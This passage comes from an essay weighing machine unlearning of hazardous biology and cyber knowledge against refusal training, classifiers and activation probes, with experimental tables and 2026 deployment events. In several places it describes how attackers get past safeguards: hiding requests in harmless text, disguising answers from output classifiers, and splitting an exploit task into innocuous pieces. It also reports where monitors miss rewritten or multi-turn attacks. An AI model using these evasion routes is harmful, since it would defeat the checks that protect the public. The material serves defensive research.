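Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, offer an explanation for why this is so hard. The forget set contains a limited number of facts, but the model has to forget each one however somebody asks about it. The retain set is everything else the model knows, which nobody can list. An unlearning method has only a limited sample of each, so it has to generalise to every way of asking about the forgotten facts and to all the knowledge the model should keep.

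They built a dataset called SUITE to test both. One of its four topics is the 1986 Challenger disaster, which they broke into 25 facts. Some questions ask for a fact directly, such as how many seconds after liftoff the shuttle broke apart. Others give the answer and ask for the event, or leave out the shuttle's name and say only "the disaster of January 1986". A fact counts as forgotten only if no wording of any of these questions gets the model to reveal it.

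The retain questions get steadily further from the topic. The closest are about the shuttle Challenger's earlier flights, followed by the Columbia disaster and then other accidents and missions. Some questions, such as how deep the ocean's Challenger Deep is or how long Usain Bolt took to run 100 metres, test whether the model has merely learned to avoid a word or a sentence pattern.

Peleg and colleagues first unlearned the topic with training questions adapted from an earlier dataset. The original model, a Llama 3.2 with three billion parameters, correctly answered 44% of the questions about the shuttle's other history. Four of the six unlearning methods reduced that score to zero. All but one method largely preserved general knowledge. As with RMU and virology, the loss was concentrated close to the unlearned topic.

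They then repeated the unlearning with SUITE's own training questions, which include questions about facts closely related to the forgotten ones. The two columns on forgetting count the facts that at least one question still reveals.

| Method | Facts still revealed, earlier data | Facts still revealed, SUITE | Retain score, earlier data | Retain score, SUITE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 100% | 100% | 51.1 | 51.1 |
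| GradDiff | 16% | 4% | 23.8 | 45.2 |
| JensUn | 12% | 0% | 45.7 | 49.1 |
| NPO | 96% | 12% | 40.8 | 39.8 |
| PDU | 92% | 36% | 39.5 | 46.8 |
| RMU | 100% | 100% | 46.9 | 49.8 |
| JensUn++ | 4% | 0% | 47.1 | 50.5 |

Better training data reduced the collateral loss for every method except NPO. JensUn++, Peleg and colleagues' own method, removed all 25 facts and lowered the score on the retain questions by less than one point. So some of the damage in earlier studies probably came from poor retain sets and was avoidable.

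With SUITE, RMU preserved almost all of the model's other knowledge, but the model still gave every targeted fact in answer to at least one form of question. RMU also did worse in Li and colleagues' experiments when the retain texts resembled the forget texts. A developer who wants to protect ordinary virology would need a method that can learn from such similar texts, and RMU doesn't seem to be one.

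The Challenger disaster is also a much easier target for unlearning than biological weapons. It has a name, a date and a short list of facts, and historians broadly agree on which facts belong to it. Nobody has written a list for virology that marks every fact as hazardous or harmless and that experts would accept.

### Can anyone separate hazardous knowledge from the rest?

Barez and colleagues and Bogen and colleagues both argue that, for much dual-use knowledge, no boundary exists between what is hazardous and what is useful. If they are right, better data can't help. Neither paper tests the claim experimentally, so it has to be judged on its reasoning and on evidence from elsewhere.

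Barez and colleagues distinguish knowledge, such as a particular fact, from capabilities, which come from combining many facts and skills. They observe that a model can build a harmful capability from harmless facts. For example, a model that has lost a specific software exploit may still be able to rebuild it from ordinary programming concepts. To prevent this, the developer would have to remove those concepts too, which would make the model useless to programmers.

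This argument is persuasive for cybersecurity, where a capable model can work out how a program can break from how it works. It is less persuasive for laboratory biology. Many details of a working protocol, like the unrelated dates in Deeb and Roger's relearning test, probably can't be deduced from other facts. People found them by trial and error, and a model without them would have to guess or run experiments. The argument also depends on how well a model reasons, so it is stronger for a 2026 flagship than for the small models used in unlearning research.

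Barez and colleagues suggest that a model that has unlearned one chemical synthesis might turn to another route that is harder to detect. That's possible, but they give no example of it.

A user can put the missing knowledge back through a prompt, but this only helps an attacker who already has the information or a model that can search for it. This workaround mostly limits how much unlearning improves safety and doesn't add to the loss of useful capability.

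Pasting a paper into the prompt could restore some of the useful capability that unlearning removes, since a virologist could do this as easily as an attacker could. Whether it works seems to depend on the unlearning method. A model unlearned with RMU might fail to make sense of the paper, because the paper would resemble the forget set. Unlearning would then protect better against the attacker, but the virologist couldn't get help with their own documents.

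Finally, the harm in an answer often depends on who receives it. Bogen and colleagues imagine a user who already has a recipe for a toxic molecule but doesn't fully understand it. The model could help by explaining one step, or by giving details of a single reaction that are harmless on their own. A chemistry student might ask the same question. Both people use a model with the same weights, so any change to the weights that keeps the answer from the first user also keeps it from the student.

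This is the strongest part of the argument, and no improvement in unlearning methods would answer it. Refusal training and classifiers can't know a user's intent either, but they can respond to the rest of the conversation, and a developer can relax a classifier for a vetted customer. With unlearning, the developer would need to serve vetted customers a separate set of weights, as Li and colleagues proposed.

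Unlearning may also make a model less safe. Barez and colleagues point out that a model without detailed knowledge of security vulnerabilities might fail to recognise and avoid them. A coding assistant with this gap could write insecure software for customers who never asked about hacking. Barez and colleagues don't measure this effect, but the drop in computer security scores after RMU makes it plausible.

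### The case for removing a few rare facts

Some hazardous knowledge may still be separable from useful knowledge. Bogen and colleagues accept that it may be possible to remove some data that is harmful in itself or very likely to be misused, such as the molecular structure of the smallpox virus. Few legitimate customers need details like that, and ordinary biology doesn't depend on them.

Peleg and colleagues' result with JensUn++ supports this reply. If a method can remove 25 facts about a space disaster and leave the model's other knowledge of spaceflight almost intact, it might be able to do the same for a short list of dangerous protocols. However, it would have to work on a far larger model, and on procedures with many connected steps instead of separate facts. The developer would also have to collect the dangerous material to write the forget set, which is itself hazardous.

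Narrow removal also protects less than Li and colleagues' broad approach. Removing only the weapons recipes keeps customers happy, but it leaves the surrounding expertise that could help someone reconstruct the recipes or carry them out. Capability loss is therefore a good reason to avoid broad unlearning, but the better objection to narrow unlearning is that it may achieve little.

### What the losses would mean for a developer

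The biologists and security teams that already get special access from OpenAI and Anthropic would lose the most from unlearning. If either company's flagship model lost as much computer security knowledge as Yi-34B did, it would be much less useful to the security teams. A vaccine developer would have little use for a model that produces gibberish about viruses.

The way an unlearned model fails also matters. A customer who gets a refusal at least knows the model won't help. Peleg and colleagues found that methods that only suppress an answer can produce nonsense or harmful made-up answers, which they consider unacceptable on ethical and legal grounds. They designed JensUn++ to give a polite refusal, which a customer could hardly tell apart from one produced by ordinary refusal training.

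Nobody knows how large the losses would be on a flagship model. The models in these experiments have between three billion and about 47 billion parameters, and most date from 2023 or 2024. RMU's results show no clear trend with size, since Yi-34B lost more than Zephyr in both virology and computer security, while the larger Mixtral lost less than Yi in both. A company with its own training data and thousands of domain-specific tests could probably separate hazardous knowledge from useful knowledge more precisely than academic researchers have.

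Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI gives a reason in its safety documents for leaving unlearning out of its 2026 flagship. The closest thing to a stated reason comes from researchers. Li and colleagues chose not to apply unlearning to chemistry because of doubts about lost capability. Bogen and colleagues, many of them from Google DeepMind and Microsoft Research, warn that unlearning can unpredictably damage a model's usefulness, but they were writing as researchers, not explaining a product decision. A company may have cited capability loss elsewhere. Otherwise, we can only infer that it was a reason from the measured damage and from what these companies sell.

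The inference is fairly strong for a single model that has to serve everyone. It's weaker if a developer can keep an intact copy for approved biologists and security teams, because the public version could then lose expert virology without affecting those customers. Members of the public would still lose harmless answers about vaccines and viruses, and programmers who never applied for access might get worse security advice.

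## What would it take to put unlearning into a production pipeline?

Running an unlearning method on a flagship model would cost almost nothing compared with training the model. Making the result dependable would cost more, because the developer has to choose what the model should forget, find settings that work, and repeat the tests whenever the model changes. Making the knowledge hard to restore by retraining could cost about as much as training the model again. AI companies don't publish budgets for this work, so any estimate for a flagship has to be inferred from research on much smaller models.

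### The update itself

IBM's *Teaching large language models to “forget” unwanted content*, an article on the company's website, reports one of the shortest run times for unlearning. A team under IBM researcher Nathalie Baracaldo took 224 seconds to cut a Llama model's toxicity score from 15.4% to 4.8%, without reducing its accuracy on other tasks. Retraining a model to remove unwanted data takes months and costs millions of dollars. But toxic language isn't hazardous knowledge, and a model's tone is probably easier to change than its expertise. IBM also reports unlearning biosecurity and cybersecurity hazards with a framework called SPUNGE, but gives no run time for it.

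To unlearn hazardous knowledge, RMU needed only 150 to 500 updates to three layers of a model. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026), Jin, Ma and colleagues used eight GPUs to run RMU and eight other methods on newer models. They used 2,142 updates to unlearn biology and up to 230 for cybersecurity. Each update covered 32 sequences of 4,096 tokens, so a biology run processed about 280 million tokens.

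For a given model, the computation needed for training is roughly proportional to the number of tokens. Suppose a developer trains a flagship on 20 trillion tokens, using 10^26 arithmetic operations. An unlearning run of 280 million tokens would then take

280 million / 20 trillion = 0.0014%

of the original computation, or about 1.4 × 10^21 operations. Even a hundred trial runs would add only 0.14%.

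A developer would need many trial runs. In *SHRED*, Hu, Rostami and colleagues (2026) tested an unlearning method on models of up to eight billion parameters. A single run on the largest models took 16 to 36 hours on one GPU. Trying different settings took 800 to 1,000 GPU-hours, and preliminary and abandoned runs added about half as much again. If a GPU costs $3 an hour to rent, the whole project used less than $5,000 of computing. Developing the WMDP questions cost Li and colleagues more than 40 times as much, so expert labour can cost more than the computation.

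### Deciding what to forget

A developer must turn a broad aim, such as removing knowledge useful for cyberattacks, into a collection of texts. Li and colleagues built WMDP's cybersecurity forget set by keeping only the GitHub passages that a language model rated at least 9 out of 10 for offensive detail.

Hu and colleagues checked how well the resulting forget set covers the WMDP questions. They searched the forget texts for the longer words in each correct answer, excluding common ones. At least one of these words appeared in the texts for 92.9% of the biology questions, but for only 46.1% of the cybersecurity questions.

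Many of the cybersecurity matches are probably coincidences. Hu and colleagues examined the first five and found only one whose text taught anything relevant. A question about Windows passwords matched because its answer contained "special" and a document about Android graphics memory contained "specially". Another matched because "downloads" appeared in a web address. They estimate that the forget set really covers about 10–15% of the cybersecurity questions.

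Five matches are too few for a reliable estimate. The word search can also miss real overlap, such as a document that makes the same point in different words. Still, the forget set seems to leave out much of what the test covers.

This isn't necessarily a flaw in WMDP, because its developers wanted methods that could remove a whole subject after training on a sample. SHRED, which changes a model's predictions only for the most informative words in the forget texts, lowered the cybersecurity score by 3 to 5 points. RMU lowered it by almost 16 points on the same model. Hu and colleagues think RMU did this by disrupting the model's reasoning about the whole field, including knowledge that wasn't in the texts. A production team therefore has to choose between a precise method that needs a nearly complete list of hazards and a blunt one that can work from a sample but removes more useful knowledge.

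The retain set is also hard to build. Hu and colleagues say that an ideal one is often unavailable, and that a poorly chosen one biases the model towards its own subject matter. Li and colleagues made a biology retain set by excluding papers that contained keywords from the hazardous topics. This method is quick, but it probably also excludes many harmless papers on virology, the subject in which the model's knowledge most needs protecting. To keep those papers, a developer would need experts to sort them or a classifier that experts had checked.

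### Before or after the rest of training

If a developer unlearns hazardous knowledge before post-training, the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training that rewards good outputs) that follow may bring it back.

Jin and colleagues tested this with ordinary fine-tuning. They applied unlearning methods to three models, then trained each on 250 million tokens of general instruction examples with the life-science material removed. The table gives the WMDP scores for RMU, and the last column shows the share of the original reduction that remained after fine-tuning.

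| Model | Subject | Original score | After RMU | After RMU and fine-tuning | Reduction kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | Biology | 83.2 | 44.1 | 78.3 | 13% |
| Intern-S2 | Biology | 83.4 | 37.4 | 82.0 | 3% |
| Gemma 4 | Biology | 78.9 | 29.2 | 60.8 | 36% |
| Qwen3.5 | Cybersecurity | 57.6 | 27.5 | 40.6 | 56% |
| Intern-S2 | Cybersecurity | 58.9 | 35.7 | 51.2 | 33% |
| Gemma 4 | Cybersecurity | 50.8 | 26.8 | 35.7 | 63% |

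For example, RMU lowered Qwen3.5's biology score by 39.1 points, and fine-tuning that wasn't meant to restore the knowledge brought back 34.2 of them. Some other methods, such as NPO, lost little of their effect on biology, but they had removed little to begin with. Jin and colleagues did better with their own technique, which moves hazardous knowledge into removable parts of the model.

The experiment didn't include reinforcement learning. That stage could also revive the knowledge if it rewarded correct answers in biology or security, but this is a guess.

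These results suggest that unlearning should come last. Li and colleagues showed that this is possible by applying RMU to three finished chat models, whose conversation scores fell only slightly. But those models were much simpler than a 2026 flagship, which has also learned to reason at length, use tools and refuse certain requests. A late change to the weights could disturb any of these abilities. The developer would also have to repeat much of the safety testing or delay it until unlearning was finished.

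### Repeating the work for every version

A company usually produces a series of checkpoints, updates the released model and sells smaller versions, and each set of weights needs its own unlearning run.

Settings that work for one model may not work for the next. With RMU, Li and colleagues computed the losses at layer 7 in two of their models and layer 15 in the third. In Jin and colleagues' experiments, RMU's weight on preserving ordinary behaviour ranged from 4.45 for Gemma 4 to 634 for Qwen3.5. The best method also changed with the subject. On Gemma 4, a method called PDU reduced the cybersecurity score to 25.1%, about what guessing would give, but left the biology score at 69.4%.

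Each run also needs broad retesting. Jin and colleagues counted a method as having collapsed if the model lost more than half its score on any of four general tests. In cybersecurity, five of the nine methods collapsed on all three models. One of them, gradient difference, lowered Qwen3.5's MMLU score only from 82.4% to 78.6%, but its score on school-level maths problems fell from 85.8% to zero. A developer who checked only MMLU would have missed the collapse. For a flagship, the tests would have to cover coding, tool use, refusals and many languages, as well as harmless subjects close to the one being removed.

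A developer may also discover a new hazard after release and want to unlearn again. Hu and colleagues simulated this by having a small model forget invented authors in three rounds, each larger than the last. With RMU or NPO, its general score fell by about 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.08 for SHRED. The developer could avoid this build-up of damage by going back to the original model and unlearning everything at once, but would have to redo the tests.

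Developers need to check compressed versions of the flagship separately, because compression can undo unlearning. They also need to check smaller models they have trained to imitate the flagship, a process called distillation. These models may have picked up the hazardous knowledge if they were distilled before the flagship underwent unlearning.

### Unlearning followed by distillation

Distillation can also make unlearning more durable. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) first tested whether a model that behaves as if it had never learned something has really lost the knowledge. They trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone, then fine-tuned the bilingual model until its outputs almost exactly matched those of the English-only model. When they trained the fine-tuned model on Korean again, it relearned the language quickly.

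A new model, trained from random weights to match the same outputs, relearned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. The bilingual model's weights still contained Korean although its outputs no longer showed it, whereas the new model had learned only from the outputs.

In practice, a developer doesn't have a perfect model to copy. Lee and colleagues therefore proposed a method called UNDO, which has three steps:

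1. **Unlearn:** apply an ordinary method to the original model, so that it stops showing the unwanted knowledge. This model becomes the teacher.
2. **Add noise:** copy the teacher and damage the copy's weights throughout the network. The copy becomes the student.
3. **Distil:** train the student to reproduce the probabilities the teacher gives to each possible next token, until it has recovered the teacher's useful abilities.

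The second step uses the formula

student weights = (1 − m) × teacher weights + m × s × N

where N stands for random numbers of the kind used to start a new model, s sets the size of the noise, and m, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the teacher's weights the noise replaces. If m and s are both 1, the student is a completely new model. In one set of experiments, m was 0.6 and s was 0.1, so a teacher weight of 0.50 became 0.20 plus a small random amount.

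More noise makes the unwanted knowledge harder to relearn, but the student then needs more training to recover. The right amount depends on the knowledge being removed. An m of 0.2 already helped noticeably with removing Korean, but removing multiplication and division while keeping addition and subtraction required an m of at least 0.55. A developer would have to find the right value for virology by experiment.

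At its strongest setting, UNDO produced a model that resisted relearning as well as one trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, using 60–80% as much computation. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, whereas perfect filtering requires sorting all of it.

The results on hazardous knowledge are weaker. Lee and colleagues tested UNDO on WMDP with Gemma-2-2B, a model with about two billion parameters. It slowed relearning in both biology and cybersecurity but lowered MMLU scores by 4.88% on average, and other methods balanced the two about as well. The researchers suspect they trained the student too little, since they used only 0.015% as much text as the original pretraining. They expect a developer with more computing power could do better.

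### The bill for a flagship

If the 60–80% figure held for a training run of 10^26 operations, UNDO would take another 6 × 10^25 to 8 × 10^25.

That is probably too low, because Lee and colleagues measured computation in training steps, and a distillation step takes more computation than an ordinary one. The teacher has to process the same text as the student. As a rule of thumb, processing text takes about a third of the computation of a full training step, so a teacher the same size as the student adds about a third to the total.

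| Option | Operations beyond the original run | Share of the original run |
|---|---|---|
| One unlearning run | 1.4 × 10^21 | 0.0014% |
| A hundred trial runs | 1.4 × 10^23 | 0.14% |
| UNDO, counting steps only | 6–8 × 10^25 | 60–80% |
| UNDO, including the teacher | 8 × 10^25 to 1.1 × 10^26 | 80–107% |
| Retraining on filtered data | 10^26 | 100% |

If the teacher is counted, UNDO saves little or no computation compared with retraining. Its main advantage would be that it avoids labeling the whole pretraining dataset. These figures are also a large extrapolation. The language experiments used a model with 100 million parameters and two billion tokens, or about 1.2 × 10^18 operations, and a run of 10^26 operations is more than 80 million times larger.

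Many companies already distil their models, training smaller ones to imitate larger ones because small models are cheaper to run. Lee and colleagues point out that such a company could first unlearn hazardous knowledge from the larger model at very little extra cost, since it was going to pay for the distillation anyway.

This would protect the smaller model but not the flagship, which keeps its original weights unless the company distils it too. The student would also have to start from random or heavily damaged weights, because a small model made by trimming the original flagship, or first pretrained on ordinary web text, may already contain the hazardous knowledge. Any flaws in the teacher can also carry over. In the arithmetic experiments, RMU worked less well than another unlearning method as the step before distillation, because it had damaged addition and subtraction more and removed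 less of the model's ability to multiply and divide.

### How far research is from flagship scale

The largest model in published work on unlearning hazardous knowledge still appears to be Mixtral, with about 47 billion parameters, which Li and colleagues used in March 2024. Jin and colleagues used the newest models in October 2026: Alibaba's Qwen3.5 with 35 billion parameters, Google's Gemma 4 with 26 billion, and Intern-S2.

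All four are mixture-of-experts models. Each layer of such a model contains many small networks, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. Qwen3.5 has 256 experts per layer and uses eight at a time, plus one that is always on, so only about three billion of its parameters are active for any token. Routing complicates unlearning because the router might start sending hazardous text to experts that the unlearning didn't change. Jin and colleagues describe an earlier method, SEUF, that keeps the router's choices stable to prevent this.

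The design doesn't rule out unlearning, but the results vary by subject. RMU lowered Qwen3.5's cybersecurity score almost to chance, but in biology the model kept about a third of its original margin above chance, even before any further fine-tuning.

Anthropic and OpenAI don't disclose the sizes of their flagship models. DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model from early 2025, has 671 billion parameters, about 14 times as many as Mixtral, and a 2026 flagship may well be larger. Larger models could be harder to change without side effects, or easier because they have more room to keep subjects apart. Nobody can tell which from experiments on models as small as Mixtral.

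### Can cost explain why developers don't use it?

Compute requirements can't explain why developers leave out the less demanding kind of unlearning. A company that can use 10^26 operations for training can also do a hundred trial runs at 0.14% of that. This kind might be enough for a closed model, where most attackers can only send prompts.

The cost of durable unlearning is a better explanation. Few companies would want to pay for something close to a second training run, especially when nobody has shown that UNDO works on a large model. But a company that already distils smaller models from scratch wouldn't face that extra cost. If computing cost were the main obstacle, these models would be a natural place to start.

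Labour and delay are harder to judge. Biologists and security experts would have to define the forget set, engineers would have to tune every version, and a late problem could hold up a release. That is a lot of work, but flagship developers already pay outside experts and run long safety tests before launch, so unlearning would add to an existing process.

Baracaldo gives the most direct explanation from someone at an AI company. In the IBM article, she says that unlearning methods "are still in their infancy and they don't yet scale well". She is talking about unlearning in general, not a decision on a particular flagship. Her objection is that the methods aren't ready rather than that they cost too much, though an unreliable method can add to the cost because it needs more tuning and testing. A developer could reasonably decide that the specialists needed for this work would achieve more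 by improving its other safeguards, but no flagship developer has published figures to show whether this is true.

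## Why do developers rely on refusal training and classifiers instead?

Refusal training and classifiers let a closed-weight developer keep control that it would lose with unlearning. The developer can change the safeguards after release, vary them by topic and customer, watch how people try to get around them, and measure how many attacks they stop. The best evidence that developers value this control is that Anthropic serves the same model to the general public and to vetted specialists, with different safeguards for each group.

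### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Anthropic, aims to stop universal jailbreaks, which work on most of the dangerous questions in a field. Someone without training needs help at many steps to make a weapon and can't tell a wrong answer from a right one, so a jailbreak that works only once or twice is of little use. For example, if an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each of ten independent steps, the chance of getting detailed answers to all ten is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%.

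The researchers begin with a constitution, a list of rules in plain language about what the model may and may not discuss. For chemical weapons, it permits explanations of high-school chemistry and forbids help with acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals. A version of Claude without refusal training then writes example questions and answers for each category. The researchers create more examples by translating and rewording these and adding known jailbreaks, then fine-tune two language models on the results.

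One of these classifiers reads the user's prompt. The other reads the answer as the main model writes it, and after every token estimates how likely the whole answer is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system cuts the answer off.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 actively participated. They tried to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for up to $15,000 a report. In more than 3,000 estimated hours, nobody found a single jailbreak that got answers to all ten with at least half the detail an unrestricted model would give. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it useless as a product.

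Sharma and colleagues then built a lighter version with new rules, aimed only at chemical weapons. In automated tests, the guarded model blocked over 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for refusal training alone. The new version raised the refusal rate on a sample of 5,000 real conversations by 0.38 percentage points and increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. The human attackers had spent their 3,000 hours only on the prototype, so no single system had both that testing and the low refusal rate.

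### Making classifiers cheap

Later testers found that they could get past classifiers of this kind by scattering a request through harmless-looking text, or by having the model disguise its answer so that it looked harmless to a classifier that couldn't see the question. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) responded in *Constitutional Classifiers++* with an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the question.

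The exchange classifier cost 50% more to run than the earlier pair. To save computing, Cunningham and colleagues added a linear probe, which reuses activations that the main model has already calculated:

p = σ(w · a + b)

Here a is the list of activations for the current token across all the model's layers, w and b are numbers learned in training, and σ turns the result into a probability of harm. On a model with 27 billion parameters, this calculation takes about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with four billion parameters takes about eight billion operations per token.

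In the final system, the probe screens all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. The system then blocks or allows the exchange based on a weighted combination of the probe's and classifier's scores.

| System | Computing cost (earlier pair = 100) | High-risk jailbreaks found | Attempts | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
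| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

These figures are relative to the compute used by the earlier classifiers, not by the model they guard. If the earlier classifiers added about 24% to the compute needed to run the model, as in the 2025 work, the newest system would add less than 1%.

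Red-teamers also spent an estimated 1,736 hours trying to break the newest system without finding a universal jailbreak. However, the table contains few jailbreaks. At the first system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about four, so finding only one could partly be luck.

Anthropic measured the refusal rate by recording what the system would have blocked in a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate includes any harmful requests the system flagged, so false refusals were at most one in 2,000. This average can hide a higher rate in particular fields, just as a model's overall MMLU score can hide a loss in one subject after unlearning. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, which chemists and biologists would notice more than other users.

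### Google's probes for Gemini

Google DeepMind developed similar probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that read only the user's input, and reports that its findings informed the probes Google now uses in Gemini.

Their main difficulty was long prompts. A simple probe averages its score over the whole prompt, so a short harmful request in a large body of harmless code barely changes the result. This probe missed 99% of attacks in very long prompts. The researchers' preferred probe scores overlapping windows of ten tokens and uses the highest score. It missed only 3% of the long attacks, even though they trained it only on short prompts.

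The table compares this probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model that they prompted to do the same job.

| Prompts | Error counted | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts | False alarm | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Ordinary very long prompts | False alarm | 1.23% | 0.7% |
| Harmless security questions | False alarm | 6.71% | 14.09% |
| Harmless security conversations | False alarm | 11.48% | 19.67% |
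| Short attacks | Missed attack | 8.58% | 8.58% |
| Very long attacks | Missed attack | 3.03% | 6.06% |
| Attacks spread over a conversation | Missed attack | 26.25% | 13.51% |
| Known jailbreaks | Missed attack | 2.41% | 8.74% |
| Attacks rewritten by a model | Missed attack | 42.46% | 20.65% |

The probe's overall error was close to Flash's, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Sending the 8% of prompts with the least certain scores to Flash reduced the error further, though the margins of uncertainty are wide. Both methods still missed many attacks. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the rewritten attacks, so the results don't show how often skilled human attackers would succeed.

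When Kramár and colleagues set the score at which the probe raises an alarm, they counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because attacks are rarer than ordinary requests. A developer can move that threshold whenever its priorities change. Unlearning involves a similar trade-off, but the developer fixes it in the weights before release.

### What the developer can change after release

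In June 2026, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 after a reported jailbreak, and Anthropic suspended the model for all users. Worldwide access returned on July 1 (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). During the suspension, Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the reported technique. This took under three weeks and didn't require changing the flagship's weights.

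The new filter was a quick fix, but it rejected harmless programming tasks more often, as The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* reports. By September, Anthropic had adjusted the safeguards for its next model, Fable 5.1, to make fewer such mistakes than Fable 5's had at launch. With unlearning, each correction would have required changing the model and repeating its capability tests.

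Classifiers can also draw distinctions that would be hard to make by removing knowledge from a model's weights. Anthropic sorts cyber activity into four groups to decide what to allow, monitor or block (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*). Fable 5.1 will look for vulnerabilities in source code, which defenders usually have, but not in compiled programs, because people searching those are more often attackers. Both tasks use much of the same knowledge, so removing it to block one would probably damage the other.

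A classifier also records what people tried. Anthropic's safeguards plan for its earlier ASL-3 standard included more powerful offline classifiers to search for jailbreaks that the real-time ones had missed. The company also monitors outside reports of possible cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5, which researchers can submit through the bug-bounty site HackerOne. When an unlearned model gives an attacker a useless answer, the developer gets no comparable alert unless it also runs a classifier.

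Refusals are easy to count, so a developer can test refusal training on thousands of prompts. Fable 5.1 responded harmlessly to 94.67% of harmful requests across 16 policy areas and seven languages when tested without its production classifiers or special instructions. On Anthropic's website, where every conversation starts with written instructions to the model, the figure was 99.53%, and the model refused 0.34% of harmless requests. Anthropic can edit those instructions without retraining the model.

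The 16 areas include subjects such as influence operations, where the harm comes from how someone uses ordinary skills, so unlearning would help little. A developer needs refusal training and monitoring for these harms anyway, and extending them to biology probably takes less work than setting up a separate unlearning process.

### One model for two groups of customers

In September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model with identical weights. Fable 5.1 is for everyone, while Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards for vetted people and organisations. Approved life scientists could use Mythos 5.1 at launch, and Anthropic planned to add approved security specialists soon after. Mythos 5.1 also powers Claude Security, a product that scans business customers' code for vulnerabilities.

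Because the biology classifiers sit outside the weights, a developer can serve the same model to a vetted virologist and a member of the public, and apply the classifiers only to the member of the public.

OpenAI is moving in the same direction. In September 2026, it said it planned to introduce less restrictive cyber safeguards for GPT-6 Astra through a programme called Daybreak. It described this as a change in safeguards rather than a separate model for security specialists.

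Developers can turn a classifier off for approved users. Unlearning changes the weights themselves, so Li and colleagues' plan requires a second, intact set of weights for those users. Separate permissions for four subjects might require up to 2^4 = 16 sets of weights, but only four on/off settings with classifiers.

Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* makes the related argument that, with pretraining data filtering, a developer that wanted both a filtered and an unfiltered model would have to train two models, at a prohibitive cost. This argument is much weaker against unlearning, which costs little to run. The main burden would be testing, updating and serving a second set of weights, and no developer has published an estimate of what this would cost.

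Tiered access is the strongest evidence of a preference for classifiers over unlearning, because Anthropic used classifiers to provide it, whereas Li and colleagues had proposed using unlearning. This doesn't show whether Anthropic chose classifiers for convenience or because it didn't trust unlearning to work.

### Does refusal training have a clearer goal?

Another possible reason is that refusal training tells a model what to do, while unlearning only tells it what not to do. The difference shows up in the quantities that training adjusts. Let x be a harmful request, r a suitable refusal and y the harmful answer. Refusal training tries to reduce

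−log p(r | x)

where p(r | x) is the probability that the model gives the refusal. This quantity reaches zero when the model is certain to refuse, so training has a natural end point. Gradient ascent, the simplest kind of unlearning, tries to increase

−log p(y | x)

which grows without limit as the probability of the harmful answer approaches zero. The formula provides no point at which to stop and no answer to give instead. Training can therefore push the model further and further from normal language. This helps explain why some models collapsed in Jin and colleagues' tests.

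But many unlearning methods do train the model toward a target. Eldan and Russinovich's method uses a substitute for each word, and JensUn++ uses a polite refusal. RMU's target specifies only an internal state, not what the model should write.

So the argument works against gradient ascent but not against unlearning in general. A clear target also doesn't guarantee that the knowledge is removed. Training on wrong answers has a clear target, but it failed Deeb and Roger's relearning test on facts from pretraining.

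The remaining difference is that refusal is easier to check. A developer can see immediately whether a model refused, but needs relearning tests or similar evidence to know whether unlearning removed the knowledge.

### The knowledge is still there

Anthropic acknowledges that its current safeguards, refusal training and classifiers, "don't change the knowledge stored in the underlying model", so a determined attacker may still reach it. It also says these safeguards are difficult to make robust without harming performance on innocent requests.

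Expert red-teamers working outside Anthropic's bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system that Cunningham and colleagues tested before adding the probe, though doing so took considerable effort and automated tools. Kramár and colleagues don't claim that their probes greatly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence. After the June suspension, Anthropic said that no company could offer perfect resistance and that someone would probably find universal jailbreaks eventually, according to ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*.

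An attacker may also avoid asking for anything that looks harmful. Trajectory Labs, a company that tested Fable 5.1 for Anthropic, spent about 74 hours and over 6,500 requests trying to reproduce known exploits. It found no universal jailbreak and got no complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. But in four sessions, the testers split the task into pieces that looked harmless and got a working exploit with help from a weaker model. Anthropic expects that weaker models could have done about as well without Fable 5.1.

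Unlearning wouldn't necessarily stop this kind of attack, since each piece may require only ordinary programming knowledge. It would be more useful against an attacker who gets a direct question about something rare past a classifier, because the model might be unable to answer.

Refusal training and classifiers also fail to bind anyone who holds the weights, although current unlearning methods do little better there.

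### Would unlearning be worth adding?

A developer could also put an unlearned model behind the same classifiers, so that an attacker would need to get past both. But the better the classifiers work, the less protection unlearning adds.

Let q be the share of attacks that get past the existing safeguards, and u the share of those that unlearning would stop. Adding unlearning then stops a further q × u of all attacks. In Sharma and colleagues' automated tests, 86% of attempts got past refusal training alone and fewer than 5% got past the classifiers as well. Suppose unlearning would stop two-thirds of whatever reached it, roughly in line with the worst result for prompt attacks in Che and colleagues' tests. Out of every 100 attempts, it would then stop

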